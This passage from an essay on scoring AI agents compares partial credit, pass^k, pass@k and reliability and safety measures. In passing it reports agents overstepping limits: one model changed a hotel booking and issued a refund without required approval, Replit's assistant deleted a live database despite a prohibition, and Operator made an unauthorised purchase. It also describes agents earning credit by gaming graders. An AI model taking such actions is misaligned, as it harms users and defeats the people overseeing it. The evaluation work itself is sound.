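and this rises smoothly too. Now suppose that a test requires a sequence of $L$ tokens, such as the digits of a sum, and accepts only a perfect answer. If errors are independent, the chance of passing is $p(N)^L$. The expected number of wrong tokens is $L(1 - p(N))$, which changes in proportion to $p$. Take an answer with ten parts. If the chance of getting each part right rises from 50% to 90% in steps of ten points, the average score rises by ten points every time. The chance of a perfect answer goes from 0.1% to 0.6%, 2.8%, 10.7% and 34.9%. On a graph, that looks like nothing followed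 by a breakthrough.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on arithmetic with OpenAI's GPT-3 family. Under exact matching, the ability to add four-digit numbers seemed to appear suddenly in the largest models. When they counted wrong tokens in the same answers, performance improved smoothly with model size. They also enlarged the test sets and found that the small models' exact-match accuracy was above zero but too low for the original tests to detect. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the abilities earlier researchers had labelled emergent appeared under two metrics, exact matching and right-or-wrong scoring of multiple-choice questions.

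Later work has narrowed this conclusion. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models and compared their test results with their pre-training loss, the average error in predicting training text. On examination questions and school mathematics, the models did no better than chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. For the examinations, Du and colleagues also measured the probability the models gave to the correct choice, which has no built-in threshold, and found that it began to rise at about the same loss.

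Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, disagree with both camps. They trained the same small models many times from different random starting points and found that the models often fell into two clusters, those that had learned the skill and those that had not. In one experiment, they reset the last layer of a small Qwen model in 80 different ways and retrained each copy on text that included some exam questions. Some copies stayed near 0% because they never learned to answer in the required format, while others scored at least 25%, the level expected from guessing. The two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues measured loss instead of accuracy. A single model can therefore make a real jump, even though the proportion of models that learn the skill changes gradually.

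Changing the metric therefore removes some jumps but not others, and the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists the metric as only the first of several things to check. A smooth metric can also be the wrong one. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out that the dispute is partly about which measure reflects mastery of the task. A sum with three of its four digits right is still wrong. For someone waiting to hand a job over to an agent, the sudden rise in full passes is what matters, and partial credit is useful for showing that this rise may be coming.

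### Learning from failed runs

Developers train agents as well as test them, and the strict score has a serious weakness as a training signal. In a common method called GRPO, the agent makes several runs of one task and the method compares each run's reward $u_r$ with the group's average $\bar{u}$:

$$A_r = \frac{u_r - \bar{u}}{\sigma + \delta}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards and $\delta$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes the actions in a run more likely when $A_r$ is positive and less likely when it is negative. If the reward is 1 for a full pass and 0 for anything else, $A_r$ is 0 for every run in a group where all runs fail, and the agent learns nothing from that group.

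*Learning from All-Failed Groups via First-Visit Coverage in Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) calculates how often this happens in a simple case. If a task needs $H$ correct actions in a row and the agent takes each with probability $\varepsilon$, a run succeeds with probability $\varepsilon^H$, and a group of $K$ runs contains at least one success with probability $1 - (1 - \varepsilon^H)^K$. For an agent that is right 80% of the time on a task of 30 actions, only about 1% of groups of eight runs contain a success, and the other 99% take just as much compute to produce.

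Many runs scored as failures contain useful work. *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (2026) reports that 39% to 47% of runs in its experiments were partial successes that received the same zero as complete failures. According to Snorkel AI, BEACON, a method that rewards each verified milestone, succeeded on 92.9% of long household tasks in a text-based simulation, compared with 53.5% for GRPO.

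The partial-credit score of a whole run may not be the right reward. *ProCredit* (2026) reports that adding progress to the run's score did not help, but crediting progress to the turn in which it occurred did. Strict rewards can also work if the tasks start short. *h1* (2025) proves, for a simplified model of multi-step reasoning, that training on tasks of gradually increasing length is equivalent to rewarding each step of a long task.

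Some designers use different scores for ranking and training. Vidgen and colleagues rank agents by strict passes in *APEX-Agents* but say that the share of criteria met can be more informative for training. *sudo L7* (2026), a benchmark of 60 software engineering tasks, ranks models by runs that meet every criterion in its top two classes of importance. It also outputs a continuous reward that gives credit for partial progress and weights criteria by severity. The training argument is therefore a good reason to record partial progress but a weak reason to rank finished agents by it.

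### Warnings about dangerous abilities

If a low strict pass rate understates what an agent can do, the error is fairly safe for a buyer, who will probably keep checking the agent's work. In a test of dangerous abilities, however, the same error makes the agent look safer than it is.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how far models get through simulated attacks on computer networks. One of its exercises has 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the exercise, finishing in 3 of 10 attempts and averaging 22 steps. The next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps but never finished, so all-subtasks-correct scoring would give it zero, the same as a model that completed no steps.

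AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports further completions soon afterwards, with a newer version of Mythos Preview finishing the exercise in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer version of Mythos Preview also finished a second exercise, which the earlier version had been unable to complete, in 3 of 10 attempts. Safety staff who tracked only full completions would have seen none and then, within a short time, two models that could finish the first exercise. Staff who also tracked step counts would have had some warning. Step counts also matter in their own right, because a person with the relevant skills could take over where a model gets stuck.

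Step counts are still an imperfect warning. The steps are unlikely to be equally difficult, so a model that completes half of them may be close to finishing or may be facing an obstacle it cannot pass. An average of 16 steps also doesn't indicate when a model will first complete the whole exercise. AISI's exercises have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so both scores overstate what a model could do against a well-defended network. Partial credit is still the better choice for a safety team, because it errs toward warning too early rather than too late.

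### Credit for doing nothing

Under many rubrics, an agent can earn credit without doing anything useful, contrary to the assumption behind all these arguments. An empty answer would meet 263 of the 791 criteria (33%) that Garre and colleagues wrote for *GDP.xlsx*. Of those 263, 138 are prohibitions, such as not giving amounts in pounds where the answer should be in dollars. Another 124 are conditional, and one permits an optional remark. The agent that did nothing in the exit-interview task from *HANDBOOK.md* would earn half marks for similar reasons.

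Averaging over a list that includes conditional criteria can also penalise an agent for attempting more of the job. One such criterion requires that if the answer names a correct tenancy, it also describes the leased premises correctly. An agent that names the tenancy but gets the premises wrong loses credit it would have received by leaving the tenancy out. Strict scoring avoids this problem because every rubric in *GDP.xlsx* has at least one criterion that requires the answer to state something, so an empty answer never passes.

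Evaluators who want to average over a list like this can correct for it. If doing nothing earns $P_0$ on a task, the rescaled score

$$\frac{P - P_0}{1 - P_0}$$

is 0 for an agent that does nothing and 1 for a full pass. When $P_0$ is a third, a raw score of 60% becomes 40%. A negative result is possible too, and it means that the agent did worse by the rubric's standards than if it had never started.

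A better solution is to write the rubric so that $P_0$ is zero. Vrdoljak and colleagues enforce this automatically in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*. Their software accepts a task only if the task author's solution earns full marks and two dummy submissions fail every criterion. One dummy is the untouched code, and the other adds only a comment. For 42 of the 100 tasks, they also wrote lazy or empty solutions that the grader must score low, and for 30 they wrote cheating solutions that it must fail.

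They keep most prohibitions out of the average as well. A rule such as leaving the project's existing tests alone becomes a hard gate with no marks of its own, so an agent gains nothing by obeying it. A milder rule, the blocker, covers essential properties of the change. If $q$ is the weighted share of criteria met and $\kappa$ is a cap chosen for the task, the run scores

$$\begin{cases} 0 & \text{if it fails any gate} \\ \min(q, \kappa) & \text{if it passes the gates but fails a blocker} \\ q & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

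With a cap of 0.60, a run that does 90% of the work but misses an essential property scores 60%. Sun and colleagues use a similar arrangement for many tasks in *Agents' Last Exam*. For instance, the grader measures the surface accuracy of a design for a machined part only after the design passes a check that the cutting tool will not collide with anything.

Agents can also earn marks for real but trivial work. Li and colleagues give little weight to the simple checks that the agent can see, such as those on file formats, and put most of the marks on hidden, harder cases. Before release, *OSWorld 2.0* used people and coding agents to look for ways an agent could earn credit without doing what the user asked. For example, if the task is to find the shortest walking route and the grader checks only the places along the way, a driving route would pass.

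These precautions ensure that partial credit reflects some genuine progress, but not that the progress is useful to anyone. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, a typical run by one of the three lowest-scoring models earns between a fifth and a half of the marks. The engineers who wrote the tasks were told to ask, as a maintainer would of a proposed change, "would you merge it?", and for nearly all of those runs the answer would be no.

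## The case for counting only repeated success (pass^k)

Strict scoring and partial credit mark a run differently, but both then average over runs, so neither shows whether an agent that handled a request today would handle the same request tomorrow. Supporters of pass^k think this consistency matters most in work like customer service, where similar requests arrive thousands of times and nobody checks each result. Their score measures how likely the agent is to succeed at a task in all k attempts.

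### What a single run hides

*The test your agent never took*, from the evaluation company LayerLens, reports two runs of the same 500-task suite under identical conditions. The scores were 70.6% and 72.8%, which looks stable, but 53 tasks had a different verdict the second time. The totals imply that 32 went from fail to pass and 21 from pass to fail. The agent therefore passed 332 tasks (66.4%) both times and 385 (77.0%) at least once, and neither figure can be seen from a single run.

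Adding more tasks doesn't solve this problem. Suppose two agents each attempt 1,000 tasks once. Agent C always solves one half of the tasks and never solves the other half, while Agent D has an even chance on every task. Both will pass about 500, and nothing in the results distinguishes them. Repeated runs separate them immediately:

| | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|
| Success in a single run | 50% | 50% |
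| pass@8 (at least one of eight runs succeeds) | 50% | 99.6% |
| pass^8 (all eight runs succeed) | 50% | 0.4% |

Agent D's figures are $1 - 0.5^8$ and $0.5^8$. In a submission to the US standards institute NIST, researchers at Princeton University explain that the difference matters in practice because an agent's owner can deal with specific tasks if the agent fails on a fixed and identifiable set of them, but not if the failures change from run to run.

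### All of the runs, or any of them

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced pass^k for customer service in *τ-bench*. They worked at Sierra, a company that sells customer-service agents, and built a simulated shop with 115 tasks and a simulated airline with 50. The agent must get the information it needs from a customer played by a language model, follow a written policy, and use software tools to change the records. A run passes if the final database matches the one correct outcome and the agent's replies contain the information the customer needed. Yao and colleagues argue that a deployed agent must behave consistently over millions of such conversations, including when customers word the same request differently.

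The older measure, pass@k, comes from programming and gives the chance of at least one success in k attempts. Users care about that chance when a program's tests can pick out the one working solution among ten attempts, because the other nine do little harm. The measure also suits some threat assessments. *When Success Rates Mislead*, by the security company Irregular, points out that an attacker often needs only one success and can keep trying. Even at a 1% success rate, a success costs about $100 on average if each attempt costs a dollar.

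Pass@k can greatly overstate an agent's reliability. Brooker (2026), in *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk*, compares it to rolling a twenty-sided die and hoping for one particular number. The die succeeds on only 5% of rolls but has a pass@100 of 99.4%. Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, would reserve pass@k for simple tasks with a reliable evaluator and no person waiting for the result. Customer service usually doesn't meet these conditions. An agent that refunds the wrong order can't discard that attempt and submit a better one, because the money has already gone out.

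### Estimating pass^k

Let $\theta_i$ be the probability that the agent succeeds in one run of task $i$. If the runs are independent, the chance that $k$ of them all succeed is $\theta_i^k$, and pass^k is the average of this over the $N$ tasks:

$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\theta_i^k$$

Evaluators don't know $\theta_i$. They make $n$ runs of each task, with $n$ at least as large as $k$, and count the successes, $c_i$. There are $\binom{n}{k}$ ways to choose $k$ of the $n$ runs. In $\binom{c_i}{k}$ of those choices, every chosen run is a success. Any particular set of $k$ runs has a probability $\theta_i^k$ of containing only successes, so the share of sets that do so is right on average. This gives the estimator that Yao and colleagues use:

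$$\widehat{\text{pass}^k} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\binom{c_i}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The same reasoning gives pass@k, except that the sets to exclude are those containing only failures:

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\binom{n-c_i}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

A task with eight successes in ten runs contributes 46.7% to pass^3, because 56 of the 120 possible sets of three runs contain only successes. It contributes 100% to pass@3, because with only two failures, every set of three includes a success.

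Using $(c_i/n)^k$ instead of counting would give $0.8^3$, or 51.2%. This estimate is too high on average because the curve $x^k$ bends upwards, so a lucky count raises the result by more than an equally unlucky one lowers it. The bias gets worse as $k$ approaches $n$. With 20 runs and $k = 20$, a task with 19 successes should contribute nothing, since the agent failed once, but this formula gives it $0.95^{20}$, or 36%.

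### Why pass^k falls more slowly than a simple power

An agent that succeeds 61% of the time might seem to have a chance of $0.61^8$ of succeeding eight times in a row. That is correct for a single task but not for an average over tasks of different difficulty. Let $p$ be the average of the $\theta_i$, the single-run success rate. Then, again because $x^k$ bends upwards,

$$p^k \;\le\; \text{pass}^k \;\le\; p$$

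The lower limit applies when every task is equally hard, as for agent D, and the upper limit when the agent solves each task either always or never, as for agent C. For $k = 2$, pass^2 equals $p^2$ plus the variance of the $\theta_i$, so it rises further above $p^2$ the more the tasks differ in difficulty for a particular agent.

In the original τ-bench results from 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o passed 61.2% of runs on the shop tasks. If all the tasks had been equally hard, pass^8 would have been $0.612^8$, or about 2%, but the measured value was just under 25%. GPT-4o must therefore have solved some tasks almost every time and others only occasionally or never. This is why pass^8 can't be calculated by raising a single-run score to the eighth power.

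### Twenty runs of 507 tasks

Microsoft's Thinkingbox is the largest recent test of this kind. Its 507 tasks come from five fictional organisations: an online retailer, a hotel-booking company, a car insurer, and the internal support desks of a bank and a consultancy. The agent gets a company policy and a set of tools, and a simulated customer or employee supplies missing details when asked. A program then compares the final records with the one correct outcome, so any missing, wrong or extra change causes a failure. On 30 tasks, a model judge also checks a statement the agent had to make.

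According to Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job*, GPT-5.4 led the first twelve models, passing 65.36% of its runs. It passed only 128 of the 507 tasks (25.25%) in all twenty runs. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, report the results for eighteen models, each with 10,140 runs. Seven of them show how differently agents can arrive at similar averages:

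| Model | Single run | At least one of 20 runs | All 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 25.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 86.8% | 16.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.2% | 88.6% | 20.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 45.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 13.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 89.3% | 7.5% |

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 are too close on single runs to separate statistically, but the number of tasks completed in every run was nearly twice as high for Opus 5. GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 are also about level on single runs, but Astra's results, much like Agent C's, varied far less from run to run. Astra failed 147 tasks in every run and solved 231 of the other 360 in every run. Kimi-K3 solved all but 31 tasks at least once, and only 68 in every run.

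The last column in the table comes from the counts of tasks with twenty successes. The paper's pass^20 column uses the shortcut described above, which puts GPT-5.4 at 30.6% instead of 25.2%. Li, Ko and colleagues chose the shortcut because the unbiased estimate is zero for any task with fewer than $k$ successes, so it is not very informative about weak models. However, their figure for Claude Opus 5 exactly matches the plain count. The column therefore appears to mix two estimators, and the counts are safer for comparing models.

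Training can improve consistency much more than the average suggests. *ThinkingBox* (Kundu and Milletari, 2026) describes a task in which a traveller asks to change a $1,450 hotel booking from a suite to a cheaper room, which company policy allows only with a manager's approval. In 15 of 20 runs, Qwen3.8-27B made the change without approval, refunded money and told the traveller it was done. After 50 steps of reinforcement learning on other tasks, it left the booking and its payments alone in all 20 runs. Across the benchmark, its single-run success rate rose from 51.7% to 60.8%, while the number of tasks it passed every time rose from 38 to 107. Raising a task's success rate from 90% to 99% adds only nine points to that task's average but raises the chance of 20 successes in a row from 12% to 82%.

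### Other tests that require repetition

*Claw-Eval* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested fourteen models on office workflows and professional consultations, running each task three times. All fourteen attempted the 199 of its 300 tasks that need no images or video. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 were almost level on passing at least once, at 82.9% and 82.4%, but Opus 4.6 passed all three times on 70.4% of tasks and Gemini on 57.8%. A run passes if it scores above 0.75, so an agent can count as consistent while leaving part of the job undone each time.

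Ye and colleagues also deliberately made some of the agents' tool calls fail, as can happen when an online service is overloaded. The share of tasks that models passed at least once in three attempts (pass@3) stayed fairly stable, but the share they passed all three times (pass^3) fell by up to 24 points. Someone looking only at pass@3 would have concluded that the faults did little damage.

Models can also be inconsistent on single questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026), from a team at Google, tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, built from questions that some model had already got wrong. The five best models answered 96–98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right on repeated tries and on close variants. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports 92.4% for the most consistent model.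 Unlike in a workflow, a model answering these questions has no records to damage and no earlier step to get wrong. The stricter requirement also tests more than repetition, since a model can fail it on a variant it would get wrong every time.

### Which k?

The choice of $k$ has a large effect on the score, and evaluators rarely have a principled reason for it. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task has a pass^3 of 73%, a pass^8 of 43% and a pass^20 of 12%. The published values of 3, 8 and 20 probably reflect evaluators' budgets more than how often users need a task done. Opus 4.6's 70.4% in *Claw-Eval* and GPT-5.4's 25.2% on Thinkingbox would therefore not be comparable even if the tasks were the same.

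*Beyond Pass@k* (2025) suggests setting a reliability threshold instead. Its measure, Cover@τ, is the share of problems that a model solves with a probability of at least τ (which is unrelated to τ-bench). Raising τ shifts the measure from how much a model can do at all to how much it can do dependably. An employer who needs 95% reliability can set τ to 0.95, where Agent C scores 50% and Agent D scores zero. At a threshold of 0.5, Agent D scores 100%.

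The two measures have a simple relationship. If $C(t)$ is the share of tasks with a success probability of at least $t$, then

$$\text{pass}^k = \int_0^1 k\,t^{k-1}\,C(t)\,dt$$

So pass^k is a weighted average of the coverage at every threshold, and $k$ sets the weights. With $k = 8$, 57% of the weight falls on thresholds above 0.9, and with $k = 20$, 88% does. Choosing $k$ is therefore an indirect way to choose how much reliability to require, which a threshold would make explicit.

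A threshold doesn't remove the need for many runs, though. An agent with a true success rate of 90% on a task has a 12% chance of succeeding on all twenty runs, so twenty runs aren't enough to reliably distinguish 90% from 99% on any one task. The most informative result an evaluator can publish is the number of successes on each task, from which readers can calculate either measure.

### Repeating the same request

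A more serious objection is that repeated runs may be too similar. If an agent always produced the same output from the same input, its pass^k would equal its single-run score for any $k$, even if rewording the input slightly made it fail. Li, Ko and colleagues found something close to this when they tested several models five times on 164 short programming problems. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the same program all five times on 122 of them, while OpenAI's models did so on no more than 16. Five identical programs provide no more evidence of reliability than one. The researchers had not verified the request settings for the Claude models, and they caution against reading much into this result.

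The workflow benchmarks include some variety because a language model plays the customer. In τ-bench, Yao and colleagues set the agent's randomness to zero and relied largely on the simulated customer to make the conversations differ. In Thinkingbox, the opening request is always the same, but later replies vary in wording. Its customers are unusually easy to deal with because they are instructed to stay cooperative and not to change their minds or invent facts, whereas real customers misremember order numbers and get annoyed.

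*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) deliberately varied the requests by adding irrelevant details, reordering the instructions, paraphrasing them, or having the user correct something partway through. Across two agent designs, Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded in 96.9% of runs (155 of 160) with the original wording and 88.1% (141 of 160) with the heaviest changes tested. The study used only 20 tasks and old models, so the size of the drop may not carry over to current agents. It still supports the basic concern, as does the Princeton submission, which notes that agents often cope well with real technical faults but can fail when a request is merely reworded.

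Evaluators could fairly easily write eight versions of each request and require the agent to succeed on all of them, instead of repeating the same wording. A failure could then come from randomness or from sensitivity to wording, but a company whose customers word the same request differently may not need to separate the two causes.

### The price of repetition

Li, Ko and colleagues estimate that 10,140 runs cost $870 with GPT-5.4 and $3,206 with Claude Opus 5, and would have cost $36,803 with the older o3-pro. Each of these tasks involves only a handful of actions, and repetition is much harder to afford when a run takes hours. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* gave each model one attempt per task.

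Repeated runs are also a poor way to make the average score more precise. With one run of each of the 507 tasks, GPT-5.4's success rate would have had a standard error of about 2.1 percentage points. With twenty runs, it was 1.6. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from which tasks happen to be in the benchmark, and repeating them doesn't reduce it. Repeated runs are worth paying for to measure consistency, but an evaluator who only wants the average should spend the money on more tasks, if good ones are available.

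Pass^k is noisy when there are few tasks or runs. When the number of runs $n$ equals $k$, a single failure reduces a task's score to zero. Gupta's travel tasks, with two runs each, had a single-run success rate of 87.5% and a pass^2 of 75.0%, slightly less than $0.875^2$, or 76.6%. The true pass^2 can't be lower than the square of the true single-run success rate, but estimates from a few tasks can violate this rule. On long tasks, pass^k may also be too close to zero to be useful, which is why Khanal and colleagues use partial credit for them.

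Technical faults lower pass^k more as $k$ grows. In Thinkingbox, a run that ends in a system error counts as a failure. When Li, Ko and colleagues audited 9,157 conversations, 63 (0.7%) had ended in technical errors. If such errors struck runs at random at that rate, a perfect agent would lose 0.7 points on its single-run score but about 13 points on pass^20. A grader that occasionally rejects correct work has the same effect.

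### Consistent failure is not fewer failures

An agent can have a higher pass^k than another and still fail just as often. If a helpdesk receives 1,000 requests a day, in the same mixture as the benchmark, Agent C and Agent D will each fail about 500 of them, because the expected number of failures depends only on the single-run success rate. Judged by expected failures, the helpdesk should prefer GPT-5.4 to GPT-6 Astra, even though Astra succeeded on every run of far more Thinkingbox tasks.

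Agent C's advantage is that its failures are predictable, so the helpdesk could send the hard half of its requests to staff. This works only if someone can recognise those requests beforehand. Past results may be enough for common requests, but not for unfamiliar ones, and the agents' own confidence is of limited use. Princeton University's tracker of agent reliability shows that agents' confidence has come to match their average accuracy more closely, but their ability to tell which tasks they will succeed at has stagnated.

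Agent D would be the better choice if the helpdesk could run it on a copy of its records until an easy, reliable check passed, because it would then complete nearly every request within eight attempts. The case for pass^k is therefore strongest when requests recur, mistakes take effect immediately and nobody can check the result. If any of these conditions doesn't hold, the average or even pass@k may be more useful.

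### The same penalty for every failure

Like the strict pass rate, pass^k ignores how serious a failure is. For example, two failed runs on Thinkingbox tasks both score zero. In one, a customer asked about a support ticket for a missing parcel. The agent found the ticket and correctly described its status, but didn't put it on hold as company policy required. In the other, an insurance customer had already received two payment extensions in a year, the maximum allowed. The agent looked this up and still granted a third.

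Pass^k can rank a more harmful agent above a less harmful one. Suppose one agent makes a harmless clerical slip in one run out of twenty on every task, and another works perfectly on 98% of tasks but always pays out money it shouldn't on the other 2%. The first has a pass^20 of 36% and the second has 98%. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) objects to single success scores partly for this reason, and proposes twelve measures in four groups: consistency, robustness to changed conditions, predictability and safety. Pass^k belongs to the consistency group.

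Unwanted actions are common enough to matter. Li, Ko and colleagues examined 79,853 failed runs by twelve models and found that in 43% of them the agent had left behind at least one unwanted change or record.

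## The case for scoring harm separately from success

Narayanan and colleagues imagine two agents that manage a company's files, each completing 80% of its tasks. One fails by misnaming a folder or misplacing a file, which someone can fix in seconds. The other has permanently deleted documents from a shared drive twice, and once overwrote a configuration file that took engineers hours to rebuild. The agents are not interchangeable despite their equal success rates, because the second one's failures do much more harm.

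Harm can also go unnoticed in runs that succeed. In another of their examples, an airline's agent changes a booking correctly but skips the identity check because the caller volunteered a booking reference. The caller was the account holder, so nothing went wrong, and a grader that checks only the final database would record a full pass. But a stranger who guessed a reference could get a booking changed the same way. Counting failures by severity would miss this case because the run didn't fail. Narayanan and colleagues therefore measure rule-breaking and its severity separately from success.

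### Measuring behaviour apart from accuracy

Narayanan and colleagues at Princeton took their approach from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill. Engineers in these fields traditionally define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a given time under given conditions. Using this definition requires an agreed meaning of failure and a known range of demands. Neither exists yet for agents, since they may encounter any web page, tool or request. The Princeton researchers instead use their twelve measures of behaviour, in four groups, alongside accuracy (the ordinary success rate).

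Outcome consistency measures whether repeated runs of a task end the same way. If $\hat{p}_i$ is the share of runs of task $i$ that succeed, then

$$C_{\text{out}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(2\hat{p}_i - 1)^2$$

Outcome consistency is 1 for a task if all its runs agree and 0 if exactly half succeed. The formula treats success and failure alike, so a task that the agent completes 10% of the time scores 0.64, the same as one it completes 90% of the time, and an agent that always fails gets a perfect score. Four agents share the highest outcome consistency, 0.84, on Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, a set of questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Three of them answer between 68.5% and 79.2% of the questions correctly, and the fourth answers 12.9%.

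Pass^k gives no credit for consistent failure. Outcome consistency also overstates how consistent erratic agents are when there are few runs. If an agent has a 50% chance of completing a task, three runs will all have the same outcome a quarter of the time, and its expected score is one third instead of zero. Two other measures of consistency compare an agent's actions across runs, and another compares its costs.

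Predictability concerns whether an agent can tell when it has failed. After each task, the researchers ask the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. With that rating rescaled to $c_m$, between 0 and 1, and the outcome $y_m$ equal to 1 for success and 0 for failure, the score over $M$ results is

$$P_{\text{Brier}} = 1 - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(c_m - y_m)^2$$

Suppose two agents each succeed 80% of the time. The first always reports 80% confidence, which is correct on average but doesn't help anyone find its failures, and it scores 0.84. The second reports 95% when it has succeeded and 30% when it has failed, and scores 0.98. The second agent's owner could accept the results reported at 95% and send the others to a person.

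The robustness measures are ratios. To test sensitivity to wording, the researchers have a model paraphrase each request, then divide the accuracy on the paraphrases by the original accuracy, capping the result at 1. They compute the same ratio after injecting technical faults and after changing details such as date formats. Falls in accuracy from 80% to 72% and from 20% to 18% both give 0.9.

The overall reliability score is the plain average of consistency, predictability and robustness. An agent could get close to 1 while doing almost nothing right, as long as it failed in the same way at the same cost every time and reported that it had failed. Narayanan and colleagues intend the score to complement accuracy, but anyone who quotes it alone could badly mislead a buyer.

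### Fifteen models, two benchmarks

Narayanan and colleagues tested fifteen models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used GAIA and the airline tasks from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. They kept only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24.

Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* lists accuracy from 16.7% to 80.0% and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87, averaged over both benchmarks. The narrower range is weak evidence that reliability is lagging, because the scales aren't comparable and even the worst agent scores 0.69. Comparing model generations is more informative. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors on GAIA but no more reliable, while the newer models were slightly more reliable on τ-bench. In late November 2026 the tracker still covered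 the same fifteen models and had no results for newer ones such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5.

The GAIA results also show that reliability may have little to do with accuracy. One agent answered 76.2% of the questions correctly and another 25.7%, yet both had an overall reliability of 0.82.

Most models scored close to 1 for handling technical faults, but the test may have been too easy. Each tool call has a one-in-five chance of a fault, but in the paper's pseudocode the surrounding software then retries up to three times, with success chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. At those rates, only about 2% of calls would return an error to the agent.

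Narayanan and colleagues also argue that their measures could have given early warning of several public failures. In one, an assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. In another, OpenAI's Operator agent made an unauthorised purchase. The researchers matched each incident to relevant measures afterwards, without running the tests on the systems involved. A test for actions taken without the user's confirmation would plausibly have caught the behaviour behind the purchase, but only if it had included a task likely to prompt such a purchase.

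### Why safety stays out of the average

The safety score has two parts. Compliance, $S_{\text{comp}}$, is the share of tasks in which a model judge finds no broken rule. Harm severity is measured only where the judge does find a violation. Each such task gets a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1 for its worst violation, and $S_{\text{harm}}$ is 1 minus the average weight. The two combine as

$$R_{\text{saf}} = 1 - (1 - S_{\text{comp}})(1 - S_{\text{harm}})$$

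The product is the chance of a violation multiplied by its average severity, a standard definition of risk. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 4% of tasks, with an average severity of 0.75. Its safety score of $1 - 0.04 \times 0.75 = 0.97$ looks excellent, but in 1,000 customer requests it would commit about 40 violations. At least 20 of them would have to be in the most severe class for the average to reach 0.75. An agent with 120 minor violations in 1,000 requests would also score 0.97.

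A real agent came close to this example. In an earlier set of results, Princeton University's *Safety on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists it with a compliance of 0.97, an average severity of 0.75 and a safety score of 0.98.

Narayanan and colleagues leave safety out of overall reliability for this reason. If an agent scored 0.85 on each of the other three groups, including a safety score of 0.97 would raise its average to 0.88. They argue that safety should be judged by whether any severe violations occur, and that an agent whose behavior is safe 99% of the time and catastrophic the other 1% should not get a high score just because its catastrophes are rare. They want safety treated as a hard constraint that no amount of consistency can offset.

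But their safety score is itself an average, so reporting it separately solves only part of the problem, because averaging across benchmarks can also hide violations. The least accurate agent in the Princeton University tracker has an overall compliance of 0.67. No agent's compliance was below 0.98 on GAIA, where there are few rules to break. If the overall figure is a plain average of GAIA and τ-bench, this agent's compliance on τ-bench was only about 0.35. That would mean it broke a rule in roughly two-thirds of the customer-service tasks, compared with one-third in the combined figure.

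Small numbers cause another difficulty. The table compares two OpenAI models using scores from the Princeton University pages *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

| | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Overall reliability | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Compliance | 0.949 | 0.936 |
| Average severity of violations | 0.625 | 0.600 |
| Safety score | 0.968 | 0.962 |

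GPT-5.5 is much more accurate than GPT-5.2, but the two models are effectively tied on safety. A separate harm score should reveal when a more accurate model is less safe, and GPT-5.5 does score slightly worse, but the difference appears to be a single run. The percentages fit a test of 78 runs, three for each of the 26 tasks, with violations in four runs by GPT-5.2 and five by GPT-5.5.

Even if an agent had no violations in 78 independent runs, its true violation rate could still be as high as 3.8%, at 95% confidence. Evaluators would need about 3,000 runs without a violation to show that the rate was below 0.1%, and more if many of the runs repeated the same tasks. Narayanan and colleagues mention that aviation regulators aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. No agent benchmark could establish a rate that low, and engineers don't rely on repeated trials alone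 to establish it for aircraft.

### Gates and capped scores

Hard gates are a simpler way to stop good work from compensating for a serious breach, because they apply to each run before averaging. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, a failed gate sets the score to zero and a failed blocker caps it. The cap affects only runs that would otherwise score above it, so with a cap of 0.60, a run that would score 0.50 keeps that score even if it fails a blocker.

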